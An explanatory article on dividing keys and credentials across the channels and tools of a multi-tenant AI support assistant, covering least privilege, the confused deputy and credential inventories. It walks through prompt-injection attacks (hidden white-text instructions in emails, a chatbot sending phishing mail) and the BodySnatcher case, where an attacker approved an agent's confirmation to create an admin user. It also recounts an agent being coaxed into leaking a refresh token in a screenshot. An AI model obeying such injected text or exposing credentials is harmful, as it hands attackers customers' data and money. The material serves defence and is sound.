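# Separating keys and credentials across the channels and tools of an AI system

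## What the credentials in an AI system do, and why one set for everything is dangerous

A credential is something a person or program presents to gain access to a computer system, such as a password, a token, or an API key (a secret string that a program sends with its requests). AI systems need a growing number of them. A company that uses a language model for customer support will usually connect it to several places where customers write and several outside services where the model can look things up or get things done. Every connection requires a credential. Separating credentials means dividing them so that someone who steals one, or who fools the program that holds it, gets into only one part of the system.

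Most of this reasoning comes from two papers, published in 1975 and 1988, about computers that many people shared. Language models have made it more pressing, because a stranger can steer a model just by writing to it.

### A support assistant with 50 tenants

A hypothetical company runs a support assistant for 50 businesses. Each business is a tenant, meaning a customer organisation whose data must stay separate from other customers' data on the same system. One model serves all 50. It receives messages through three channels (web chat, email and Slack) and replies on the channel each message came from. Each conversation is a session with its own context and limits.

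The model can also request calls to four tools, which are outside functions or services. The first is the ticket system, where complaints go. The second is the store of customer records, with names, addresses and orders. The third pays refunds through a payment service. The fourth sends new emails to any address, which is separate from replying on the email channel.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. The model receives a description of each tool and writes a structured request, then a host program called the runtime runs the tool and returns the result. The runtime normally holds the credentials.

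Now a customer of one tenant, a furniture shop, emails to say that her lamp arrived broken and she would like her £40 back.

| Step | What happens | Credential presented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The email connector fetches her message from the shop's support mailbox | Mailbox token |
| 2 | The connector passes the message to the runtime, which opens a session for the shop | Internal service token |
| 3 | The runtime sends the text to the model | Model API key |
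| 4 | The model asks for her order, and the runtime looks it up | Customer-records credential |
| 5 | The runtime opens a ticket | Ticket-system credential |
| 6 | The runtime refunds £40 | Payment credential |
| 7 | The runtime emails a receipt to the shop's bookkeeper | Outgoing-email credential |
| 8 | The connector sends the reply to the customer | Mailbox token again |

One £40 refund used seven credentials. The customer presented none of them and sent only text. All the authority came from the shop and the company that runs the assistant.

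### Credentials that open doors, and keys that protect data

The word "key" has two meanings here. An API key is a credential that gives access to whoever presents it. A cryptographic key is a secret or public number used to encrypt data, sign it or verify a signature. The lamp refund used several cryptographic keys. The customer's mail provider probably signed her message with a private key, and the shop's mail server checked the signature with the matching public key. The ticket database encrypted the new ticket with another key before writing it to disk.

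A stolen key can do more harm than a stolen credential. Someone who steals the ticket-system credential can use the ticket system until an administrator cancels it. Someone who steals the encryption key and a copy of the database can read that copy permanently, since changing the key protects only what the database encrypts afterwards. A stolen signing key can be even worse, because if it signs access tokens, the thief can make new ones at will. Because of these risks, operators often derive separate keys for each tenant and channel from one well-guarded key.

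Scope, audience and lifetime limit what a credential can be used for. Scope is the actions and data it permits, such as refunds of up to £100 on the furniture shop's orders. Audience is the one service that should accept it, so the ticket system should refuse a token meant for the payment service. Lifetime is how long it works. A thief can keep using a stolen token with a narrow scope if it never expires, and can use one that covers all 50 tenants against any of them, even if it expires in five minutes.

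All three limit misuse without detecting it. Surapani and colleagues point out that a common scope, such as permission to send email, does not specify the recipient or the task. A plain API key works for anyone who holds it, so the service cannot distinguish a request the operator wanted from one an attacker planted.

### Least privilege

The standard rule for how much access a credential should grant comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every principal, their term for an entity to which a system grants authorisations, should work with the fewest privileges its job requires. Their example is the military rule of "need-to-know", under which rank or clearance alone does not entitle anyone to a document.

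The same paper gives a civilian example of such divisions at an airline. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for the flights he is responsible for. The airline might keep that list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

Saltzer and Schroeder argue for the rule mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so their argument holds even when no one is malicious. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that needed one token for a routine code review but read entire configuration files, over ten sessions. One file held production, HR and analytics secrets together, and production passwords and HR tokens leaked. If the token had been in its own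 file, reading the whole file would have exposed only that token.

A second benefit comes after the event: when someone misuses a privilege, investigators need only check the few programs that had it.

In practice, few systems come close to granting only the permissions that are needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, of which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. Some unused permissions are still necessary, for example in emergencies, but those hardly account for the 99% that went unused.

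They also give an example with an AI agent. A user connects a coding assistant to GitHub with an older type of access token and asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository. The task requires two read-only tools, but the token gives the assistant access to about 40, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can reach.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits how much authority a program has, but *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a program that did damage even though it had a good reason for each of its privileges.

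The program was a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. The operators also wanted it to record usage statistics in a file in SYSX, the system directory where the compiler was stored, so they gave it a licence to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

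The obvious repairs fail. If the compiler refused all file names in SYSX, it would block users who have legitimate access to files there. If it refused only the billing file by name, other sensitive files in the directory would remain exposed, and someone would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular write. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.

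Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not give it one for the billing file without the right to write to it.

The assistant's runtime is much like the compiler. The customer's email supplies the order number, just as the compiler's user supplied the file name, and the runtime supplies the authority. If the order belongs to somebody else, the payment service still receives a valid credential and pays unless another check stops it. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case in an office inbox. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent hands the job to a second agent for finance without passing on the read-only limit, and the payment goes through on a valid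 credential.

### Why a language model makes a poor holder of authority

Unlike Hardy's compiler, which treated a file name as data, a language model receives the operator's instructions, the customer's email and the results of earlier tool calls as one run of text, and predicts what comes next. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting text into the model's input to make it follow their instructions. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system and can simply send an email, or a CV with a hidden line telling a recruiter's model to approve the candidate.

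That last example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which puts the visitor's text in a slot where the database can never run it as a command. A prompt has no such slot, so David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that a classic confused deputy can be repaired, whereas with a model the designer can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack.

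Better training helps, as Surapani and colleagues accept, but it is not enough. Models can learn to give an operator's instructions precedence over text from third parties, and they then propose fewer unauthorised actions. But an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a defence stops 98% of attempts, and the attacker sends one differently worded email to each of the 50 tenants. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. That failure rate might be tolerable in a chatbot that only produces text, but it is too high for a system that can move money.

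The harm an injection can do depends on the tools the model can use. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes this to delegated authority, which turns a harmful output into an email, a transaction or a database update. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) adds that broad or long-lived permissions increase the harm. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools.

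Cases from 2026 support his point. In April, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded that the firm Capsule Security had found ways to use public forms to extract corporate data from agents built on Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. Both companies issued patches. By September, Agentforce had a new set of weaknesses, named SalesBleed, which Poireault (2026) described in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. Text from a public web form could again steer an agent with access to customer data, and the attacker could reach whatever the agent's query tool could read. Salesforce fixed those weaknesses too. The patches closed particular routes, but each time the query tool's permissions determined how much data could be taken.

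Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, recounts how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned over $50,000 in bug bounties by testing customer-service chatbots over a few weekends. Some of them would email a transcript of the chat on request. He got a chatbot to send a phishing message from the company's own trusted address by forging a sender's address and typing a simple instruction.

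### One account for everything

The quickest way to build the support assistant is to create a single service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person, and give it access to every mailbox, chat, Slack workspace and tool. With 50 tenants, each with 3 channels and 4 tools, one long-lived secret in a settings file then gives access to 50 × (3 + 4) = 350 connections. The lamp refund needed five of these, which were the furniture shop's email channel and its four tools.

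Suppose an attacker emails the shop about a broken lamp and adds a paragraph of instructions in white text on a white background. If the model follows them, the account's permissions allow the runtime to:

- search the customer records of all 50 tenants and email the results to an outside address
- refund orders that the attacker has placed with any of the tenants
- open the other 49 support mailboxes and look for password-reset links, which lead to further accounts
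- post a malicious link in every tenant's Slack workspace under the assistant's name

The first of these requires three things: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Parkinson and colleagues stress that the danger comes from an agent having all three together, and that no single call reveals it. For a support assistant, reading records and sending email are each normal.

A careful runtime might still prevent much of this, for instance by filling in the tenant's name itself so that the model cannot choose another. But that check would be the only protection keeping one shop's email from affecting 49 other businesses, and it would not stop a thief who copies the secret from the settings file and bypasses the assistant. Saltzer and Schroeder compare data under uniform protection to diamonds in a single vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them.

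Sharing one credential also makes cleanup harder. The payment service and the ticket system log every action under the same account name, whichever channel or tenant it came from. Cancelling the account stops the attacker but also cuts off support for all 50 tenants, which gives the operator a reason to hesitate during an attack. With separate credentials, the same email might still get the attacker a refund he was not owed from the furniture shop, but the session would have no credentials for the other 49 tenants.

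A single account has the advantage of simplicity. Saltzer and Schroeder want protection mechanisms to be small and simple, and 350 hand-made passwords would be complicated to manage, with staff liable to lose any of them. But they also warn against mechanisms that all users share and depend on, and software can issue short-lived tokens, one per tool, without anyone handling a password. Effort is still a fair concern. Surapani and colleagues observe that heavy governance drives people to set up unregistered agents, often on shared keys, and they want the governed route to be the easier one.

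## List every credential and work out what it can reach

The company behind the support assistant has to find its credentials before it can divide them. Many companies do not know which AI agents they run. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 and reported unknown agents at 82% of enterprises. Token Security, which sells software for finding such agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the true share may well be lower.

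The company needs an inventory of its credentials, with one row for each. Staff can use it to work out each credential's reach, meaning everything a thief could read or do with it, including by using any other credentials it exposes.

### Making the inventory

The search for credentials starts in the company's own files. Credentials turn up in the runtime's settings, in scripts and in environment variables, which are values that a program receives when it starts. They are also in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them still valid.

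A search of files will miss the credentials that other companies hold. When an employee clicks "allow" so that an AI tool can read their email, the email provider issues the tool a token under OAuth, a standard that lets one service use an account on another without knowing the password. The tool's maker keeps that token on its own servers. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports findings by the security vendor Nudge Security that this access lasts until someone revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. The data travels between two cloud services without crossing the company's network, so monitoring the network does not reveal it. To find these credentials, staff have to check the administrator's pages of every service that issues them.

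The list also needs a row for each agent that employees have built inside a project tracker or sales database. These agents are easy to miss too. Many run on their creator's credentials, so the logs record the agent's actions under the employee's name.

Suppose the company has begun to separate its credentials but has not finished. Four entries from its inventory, with the fields running down the side, might look like this:

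| | Mailbox token | Customer-records key | Payment key | Model API key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Email engineer | Database engineer | Payments engineer | Platform engineer |
| Issuer | Shop's mail provider | Customer-records store | Payment service | Model provider |
| Tenants | Furniture shop | All 50 | Furniture shop | All 50 |
| Channels | Email | All 3 | All 3 | All 3 |
| Tools | None | Customer records | Refunds | None |
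| Access | Read and send | Read and write | Refunds up to £100 | Run the model |
| Lifetime | 1 hour | No expiry | 90 days | No expiry |
| Stored in | Email connector | Runtime's settings file | Secret store | Runtime's settings file |
| How to revoke, and what stops | Mail provider's admin page; the shop's email | Records store's admin page; lookups for all 50 tenants | Payment dashboard; the shop's refunds | Provider's console; the whole assistant |

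The owner should be one person who can say whether the company still needs the credential. The issuer matters because only the issuer can usually revoke a credential. Under storage, staff should list every copy, including those on other companies' servers.

The mailbox token expires after an hour, but the connector uses a refresh token, which is a long-lived credential, to get a new one each hour. A thief with the refresh token can do the same, so it needs its own row. The model API key doesn't give access to any tools, but losing it can still be expensive. Thieves used about $600,000 of AI credits with one key stolen from METR, which evaluates AI models, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026).

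The last field is there because people hesitate to cancel a credential when they don't know what depends on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports a survey of more than 500 security professionals by the SANS Institute, a training organisation. The survey found that 92% of organisations did not rotate their machine credentials (replace them with new ones) every 90 days, because they feared breaking service accounts.

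### Counting what a credential opens directly

A message for one of 50 tenants arrives on one of 3 channels and can lead to a call to one of 4 tools. Each tenant's channels and tools can pair up in 12 ways, so there are 600 combinations, more than the 350 connections.

To count what a credential opens, multiply its entries for tenants, channels and tools. The customer-records key opens 50 × 3 × 1 = 150 combinations and the furniture shop's payment key opens 1 × 3 × 1 = 3. Different ways of dividing the credentials give these results:

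| One credential for each | Credentials needed | Combinations each one opens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 1 | 600 |
| Channel | 3 | 200 |
| Tool | 4 | 150 |
| Tenant | 50 | 12 |
| Tenant and channel | 150 | 4 |
| Tenant and tool | 200 | 3 |
| Tenant, channel and tool | 600 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row multiply to 600, so the company can reduce what each credential opens only by having more credentials. Dividing by tenant is the best compromise. It takes 50 credentials and cuts the number each one opens from 600 to 12, or by 98%. Full separation takes another 550 credentials to cut that number from 12 to 1.

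These counts treat all combinations as equal, but some matter more than others. A key that can only read tickets, but for every tenant, reaches 150 combinations, while a key to everything at the furniture shop reaches 12 but can pay out the shop's money.

Separating keys by channel can also give less protection than it appears to. The payment service does not distinguish between refunds that began in email and those that began in web chat. If the company gives each channel its own payment key for the furniture shop, a thief can refund the same orders with the email key as with the web chat key, unless the company sets a lower limit on one of them. Separate keys still help in an emergency because an administrator can cancel the email key without stopping refunds in web chat and Slack.

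### Adding the secrets found on the way

The mailbox token opens no tools, so the count above leaves it out. But the mailbox may contain password-reset links for other accounts. To find the full reach of a credential:

1. List everything it can read or change.
2. Look there for other credentials, and include any that it can be used to create.
3. Add everything those credentials open.
4. Repeat until a round adds nothing new.

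A fully separated credential that opens only the furniture shop's tickets from the email channel has a direct count of 1. But last year an engineer fixing a failed import pasted the customer-records key into one of those tickets. That key covers all 50 tenants and never expires, so a thief who uses the ticket credential to read that ticket can reach another 150 combinations, for a total of 151. The inventory still shows a direct count of 1 for the ticket credential because the credential itself hasn't changed.

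Storing separate credentials together can undo the separation. If the runtime keeps 600 of them in one settings file, anyone who can read that file has all 600.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a similar problem with the coding assistant that leaked passwords during code reviews, a case that NordLayer, a seller of network security, made public in November 2026. The project's instructions told the assistant to read the settings file, and for three weeks it sent the full contents to an outside AI service each time it did. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project that had no such file, it fetched all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. An inventory sorted by storage place would have shown the code-review token next to the production passwords. The file was also no longer the only place that held these credentials. Okta's *The Secrets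 Agentic AI Leaves Behind* calls a secret "shared" once more than one user or place has it, and each extra copy belongs in the inventory's storage field.

In NordLayer's second case, an employee wanted an AI assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, the company's documentation platform, but the official MCP connection appeared to block them. The employee asked whether an API token would offer another way in, and it did, though nobody had listed that route. If the company had checked only the official connection, it would have concluded that the assistant couldn't reach those pages. Sorting the inventory by the data each credential opens helps expose such routes, because rows for the same pages with different limits then appear together. Sorting would not have caught a token that did not exist yet, so step 2 includes credentials that someone can create.

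### Vercel and the token at Context.ai

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In April 2026 it announced that an intruder had entered its internal systems. The bulletin by Vercel (2026) and Context.ai's own statement, *Security Update* (2026), together give most of the path:

1. In June 2025 Context.ai released an office suite in which AI agents could make presentations and documents and act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google Workspace settings apparently permitted.
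2. In March 2026 Context.ai discovered an intruder in its environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The intruder had probably taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users.
3. With one of these tokens, the intruder got into Vercel's Google Workspace and took over the employee's account there, and then the employee's account on Vercel itself.
4. From that account the intruder moved into Vercel's internal systems and decrypted environment variables that customers had stored there.

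Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading its value afterwards. The intruder got variables without that mark. Vercel told customers to treat any API keys, database credentials and signing keys among them as exposed, since the intruder could use them to reach the customers' own systems. It also warned customers to rotate these secrets before deleting a project, because a stolen secret can keep working after the project is deleted.

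How the intruder first got into Context.ai is less certain. *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai*, by Hudson Rock, reports that a Context.ai employee searched for cheats for the game Roblox in February 2026 and picked up an infostealer, a type of malware that copies saved passwords and similar data. The stolen credentials included the company's Google Workspace credentials. Neither company's bulletin mentions an infostealer, but Hudson Rock considers it "highly probable" that this infection began the breach. Hudson Rock sells data on such infections, and its main evidence is that it had no other infection at Context.ai on record. Trend Micro, another security company, also begins its account with this infection.

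An employee's grant to Context.ai's office suite is the inventory row that would have revealed the path into Vercel. The employee owned the grant, Google issued it, and it gave "Allow All" access until someone revoked it. The token was stored on Context.ai's servers, which should have stood out because Context.ai says Vercel was not its customer. Google Workspace administrators can find such grants in the admin console's list of third-party apps, where Hudson Rock advises them to look for this one.

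Someone would still have had to trace what the access listed in the row led to. The row alone shows an office tool with access to one person's Google account. The danger becomes clear only after adding what that account opened, then what the employee's Vercel account opened, and so on to the customers' variables.

Context.ai also needed a list of the tokens stored in its AWS environment. In March it hired investigators, informed one affected customer and shut down the environment. It didn't learn until April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken tokens as well. Shutting down a server does not cancel tokens that someone has already copied from it. With the list, Context.ai could have asked in March for every token stored there to be revoked.

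### Salesloft Drift

Vercel's chief executive called the number of affected customers "quite limited" but gave no figure, according to iTnews' *Cloud deployment firm Vercel breached, advises secrets rotation* (2026). An August 2025 token theft targeting Drift, Salesloft's AI chat tool for sales teams, had affected far more organisations. CyberScoop reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected.

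The Record reports that the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June, and later took the tokens from Drift's AWS environment. Those tokens connected Drift to its customers' other services, so one break-in gave access to hundreds of companies. Context.ai's tokens could have allowed similar damage, since Vercel believes the compromise of Context.ai's app potentially affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

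*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the main theft to 8–18 August. The thief exported large amounts of data from customers' accounts on Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records, then searched it for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Larsen and colleagues think the main aim was to collect credentials. Cloudflare, one of the victims, searched the data stolen from it and found 104 of its API tokens. It saw no suspicious use of them but replaced them all.

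The theft of Drift's email tokens did much less harm. The thief used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Although the thief held many tokens, each opened only the mailbox it was for, so the thief could not have used them on any account that its owner had not connected to Drift.

Material, which sells security for Google Workspace, says in Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* that a breach at Composio repeated the Vercel sequence.

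### Unused agents and hard-coded keys

Most of the figures on agents' credentials come from companies that sell tools to secure them. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an analysis by the vendor Arrakis Security of thousands of its customers' agents. About 76% of the agents that were switched on had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180. The 180-day figure is the better measure of abandonment, because an agent that runs once a quarter can look abandoned after 60 days. About a quarter of the idle agents would still start if someone outside the organisation sent a request to the right web address, even without a signature to prove who sent it.

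Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* reports that 65.4% of chatbots with access to company systems had never been used but still had working access. Token Security sells identity security for agents, drew the figure from its own customers and gives no sample size. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Token Security's chief executive suggests that people treat agents as disposable experiments, and that a friendly chat window hides the credential behind it. The two vendors measured different things in different groups of customers, so their figures can't be averaged. Even if the true rate is much lower, unused agents with working access look common.

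Estimates for hard-coded keys, which someone has typed directly into a script or configuration, vary even more:

- Token Security found them behind 51% of the actions that chatbots could take in outside services.
- Arrakis found keys that never expire in the configurations of 19% of agents.
- About a quarter of developers told 1Password, which sells password and credential management, that they hard-code credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026).

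*Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to AI applications. The analysis found that 53% of the servers relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. An operator can keep a static key in a secret store instead of hard-coding it, but a thief who gets the key can use it for a long time.

Far fewer published files expose a secret. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-ons that extend what an agent can do, and found leaks in 520 of them, or 3.1%. Developers' negligence accounted for 84% of the individual problems. *The New .env*, from Radware, another security vendor, puts the share at about 0.7% for one common type of agent instruction file. In more than 80% of cases, a person had pasted in a working key and forgotten to remove it. These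 figures are consistent with the vendors' higher ones, because people are presumably more careful with files they publish than with private settings.

The support company can count its idle keys by adding each key's date of last use, which many services record, to its inventory. A key unused for 180 days isn't needed even for a quarterly job, so its owner can cancel it unless it is kept for emergencies or a yearly task.

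## Give each channel and each running agent its own identity

The inventory records what each credential can access, but the company also needs to know who is making each request. When the lamp email arrives, the runtime must determine whose orders to look up. The customer-records store must then verify that the program requesting them is the runtime. A mistake in either step can undo the benefit of narrowing credentials, because the system will use a properly limited credential for the wrong person.

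### Three questions about an incoming message

For every message, the runtime needs to know which integration sent it, which person wrote it and which session it belongs to. An integration is a program that connects a channel to the runtime, such as the furniture shop's email connector. Each question needs its own check:

| Question | Check | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which integration sent it? | A secret or signature unique to that tenant and channel | Anyone who finds the runtime's web address can submit messages as any shop |
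| Which person wrote it? | Account linking, confirmed by a login or a one-time code | Anyone who knows a customer's email address can see her orders |
| Which session does it belong to? | A separate context for each person on each channel | One customer's messages turn up in another's conversation |

Signing each message identifies an integration more safely than sending a secret with it, because a secret sent in a message is exposed to anyone who can read that message in a log. The connector uses its secret to compute a short code from the message and the time, and sends the code instead of the secret. The runtime holds the same secret and repeats the calculation to check the code. A thief who copies the code can't attach it to another message, and the runtime can refuse it once it is a few minutes old. With 50 tenants and 3 channels, the company needs 150 such secrets, which it can derive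 from one well-guarded key.

The connector's signature does not prove who wrote the message, since the connector signs forged emails too. The mail provider's signature identifies only a domain, not the person who bought the lamp. Account linking identifies the customer by matching their identity on a channel, such as an email address or a Slack account, to their account with the shop. The shop should confirm the match when it first links the accounts, by asking the customer to log in or sending a code to the phone number on her order.

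Customers need separate sessions even after they have proved who they are. In a shared session, one customer's question could reveal another's address, and injected instructions from one could affect the answers to the other. The runtime should use the session number only to route messages. If knowing the number were enough to join a conversation, it would serve as a password, and it would be an insecure one because session numbers often end up in logs and links.

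### BodySnatcher

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run IT support and other internal services. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, reported that an outsider could impersonate any user on a customer's ServiceNow system whose email address they knew. He named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

ServiceNow's chatbot can take messages from outside channels such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Each integration has a record, called a provider, that controls how the integration authenticates and how ServiceNow matches its users to accounts. When ServiceNow added providers for AI agents, it made three choices that were dangerous together:

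1. All customers received these providers with the same secret, which never changed. Anyone who learned it could send messages to every customer that had the providers switched on.
2. The providers linked accounts by email address alone. They trusted any sender with the shared secret to give a true address, and they did not ask for a second proof such as a code from the user's phone.
3. A powerful AI agent was available behind the channel. It could create records in any table of the customer's system, and ServiceNow had supplied it to everyone as an example.

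Costello thought that the shared secret and the weak linking posed little risk without the agent. An attacker could write to support staff in someone else's name, but the replies went to an address the attacker did not control. With the agent, however, Costello impersonated an administrator without having an account and got it to create a new user with full administrator rights. He then took over that user through the ordinary password reset. This worked even if the agent was not deployed on a channel, as long as it was active.

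An approval step doesn't protect a system if the attacker can give the approval. The agent asked the person in the conversation to confirm each change, and that person was Costello. He couldn't see the question, but he knew roughly when to expect it and sent a message telling the agent to proceed.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it by 30 October, replacing the providers' credentials and removing the agent. ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts, but customers running their own copies had to install the update themselves. AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the official record, which MITRE (2026) published on 12 January, also rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The record lists no exploitation, and Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps*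 (2026) also reports no known attacks.

MITRE lists the underlying weakness as execution with unnecessary privileges, which fits Costello's view that the agent made the flaw serious. But even with that agent removed, customers might have built others just as powerful, or used the same weak linking in their own integrations. AppOmni therefore advises them to require a second proof of identity when linking accounts, which would have stopped the impersonation even after the secret leaked. This requires both changing the setting and having the script that makes the link carry out the check. AppOmni also recommends reviewing agents before deployment and looking for active ones that nobody has used for 90 days.

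The support company would repeat the shared-secret mistake if all 50 Slack connectors used one secret. A technician who could read the furniture shop's settings could then submit messages as any of the other 49 businesses. With separate secrets, he could submit messages only as the furniture shop. He could still pose as the shop's manager unless the runtime also verified which member of staff each Slack account belonged to.

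### The Okta test of OpenClaw

An attacker who has taken over a genuine account can pass all three checks. Jeremy Kirk and Aidan Daly of Okta, an identity software company, tested this in *Phishing the agent* (2026) with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run on a person's own computer and take instructions through messaging apps. They assumed that a user had given OpenClaw full access to a computer, including Apple's Keychain, which stores passwords and other secrets. They also assumed that the user controlled the agent through a Telegram account and that an attacker had taken over that account.

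The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Playing the attacker, the researchers asked it to retrieve an OAuth token but not to show it in Telegram, because that would be a security risk. The agent praised their caution and displayed a refresh token in a window on the computer instead. They then reset the agent, which made it lose the earlier conversation, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. It posted the screenshot in Telegram with the token visible.

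This demonstration relied on generous assumptions and does not show how often such an attack would succeed. In other tests, agents running on Claude models often noticed suspicious requests, and Kirk says in IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* that an attacker has to work "long and slow". But noticing a risk did not always prevent it. In one test, the agent posted a refresh token in Telegram and then immediately advised the user to revoke it. A newer model might refuse more often, but the attacker would still be talking to a program with access to the whole computer.

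The messages came from the user's real account, through the real Telegram integration, and went to the user's own session. The failure was that anyone sending messages from that account could do almost anything the user could do at the keyboard, so the computer was only as secure as the Telegram account.

OpenClaw's current settings help keep people's conversations apart. According to OpenClaw's *Session management*, group chats have their own sessions, but direct messages from all channels share one session by default. That is convenient for one person who switches between apps, but if several people can write to the agent, one could see another's private messages. OpenClaw therefore recommends a separate session for each combination of channel and sender. If two members of the furniture shop's staff each write by email and Slack, they share one session by default. Separating by sender gives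 two sessions, once the agent knows which accounts belong to whom, and the recommended setting gives four.

An operator can also link one person's accounts on two channels so that messages from both go to the same session. The person no longer has to repeat things, but anyone who takes over either account can ask the agent what was said through the other.

OpenClaw can also require the operator to approve new senders, or accept messages only from senders on a list. But OpenClaw's *Security trust model* explains that anyone who can reach an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can read the transcripts of every other session on the same gateway, the program that manages the sessions. OpenClaw advises anyone hosting several organisations to run a separate gateway for each, which would mean 50 gateways for the support company.

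### How much authority a channel should carry

The weaker a channel's authentication, the easier it is to impersonate someone there, and an impostor can do whatever the channel allows. A channel should therefore carry no more authority than its authentication supports. If customers can change their bank details by web chat and by email, a strict login on web chat won't protect them, because an attacker will use email instead. To decide how much authority to give a channel, the company can ask what it would let a stranger do after passing only that channel's checks.

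For customers of the furniture shop, the limits might be:

| What the runtime has verified | What it adds to the customer's permissions |
|---|---|
| Someone is using the shop's web chat | Ask about products and open a ticket |
| An email came from the address on the order | Ask about that order, and get up to £100 back on the card that paid for it |
| The customer has logged in to her shop account | See all her orders and change a delivery address |
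| The customer has also entered a one-time code | Have a refund sent to a different card or bank account |

The shop can refund the lamp on an emailed request because the £40 goes back to the customer's own card. An impostor who forged her message could cost the shop £40 but would not receive the money. If the email asked for the money to go to a new bank account, the amount would be the same but the impostor would profit, so the shop should ask for more evidence.

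When a customer asks for something that her channel does not permit, the assistant can send her a login link. Once she logs in, the runtime can allow that one action. This extra check must use something an attacker is unlikely to have already. For example, a code sent by email does not help if the attacker can read her email.

The runtime has to enforce these limits itself. Connectors should pass it the verified facts in fields separate from the message text. A customer who writes that she is the shop's manager then gets no extra permissions, even if the model treats her claim as true.

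Extra checks do inconvenience users. AppOmni assumes that ServiceNow chose its weak account linking to make things easier for them. People also start clicking "allow" without reading when they get too many approval requests, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The shop can avoid most of these problems by verifying a customer when it links her account, and again only when an impostor could gain something.

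### How a running program proves its identity

After the runtime has accepted a message, it has to identify itself to the tools. Many systems use a static API key for this, but as NIST points out, such a key doesn't prove identity. Moving the key into a secret store doesn't fully solve the problem, because the runtime needs a credential to open the store, and the company has to keep that credential somewhere too.

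A workload identity system gets around this by checking the program itself. A workload is a running program, and SPIFFE, short for Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for giving workloads identities. SPIRE is software that implements it, using a central server and a helper program on each machine. (SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", though it has nothing to do with AI.) Suppose the runtime for the furniture shop's email runs on a machine rented from AWS. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process, which would go like this:

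1. An administrator registers the runtime with the server. The entry contains a name, such as "furniture-shop/email", and the properties a program must have to receive it. These might be the operating-system user it runs as and the location of its program file.
2. The helper proves which machine it is on. It gets an identity document from AWS and sends it to the server, which checks the document with AWS and then gives the helper a certificate of its own.
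3. The helper uses that certificate to fetch the registration entries for its machine. For each entry it requests a certificate, which the server signs, and it keeps the results ready.
4. The runtime asks the helper for its identity. It does not present a password.
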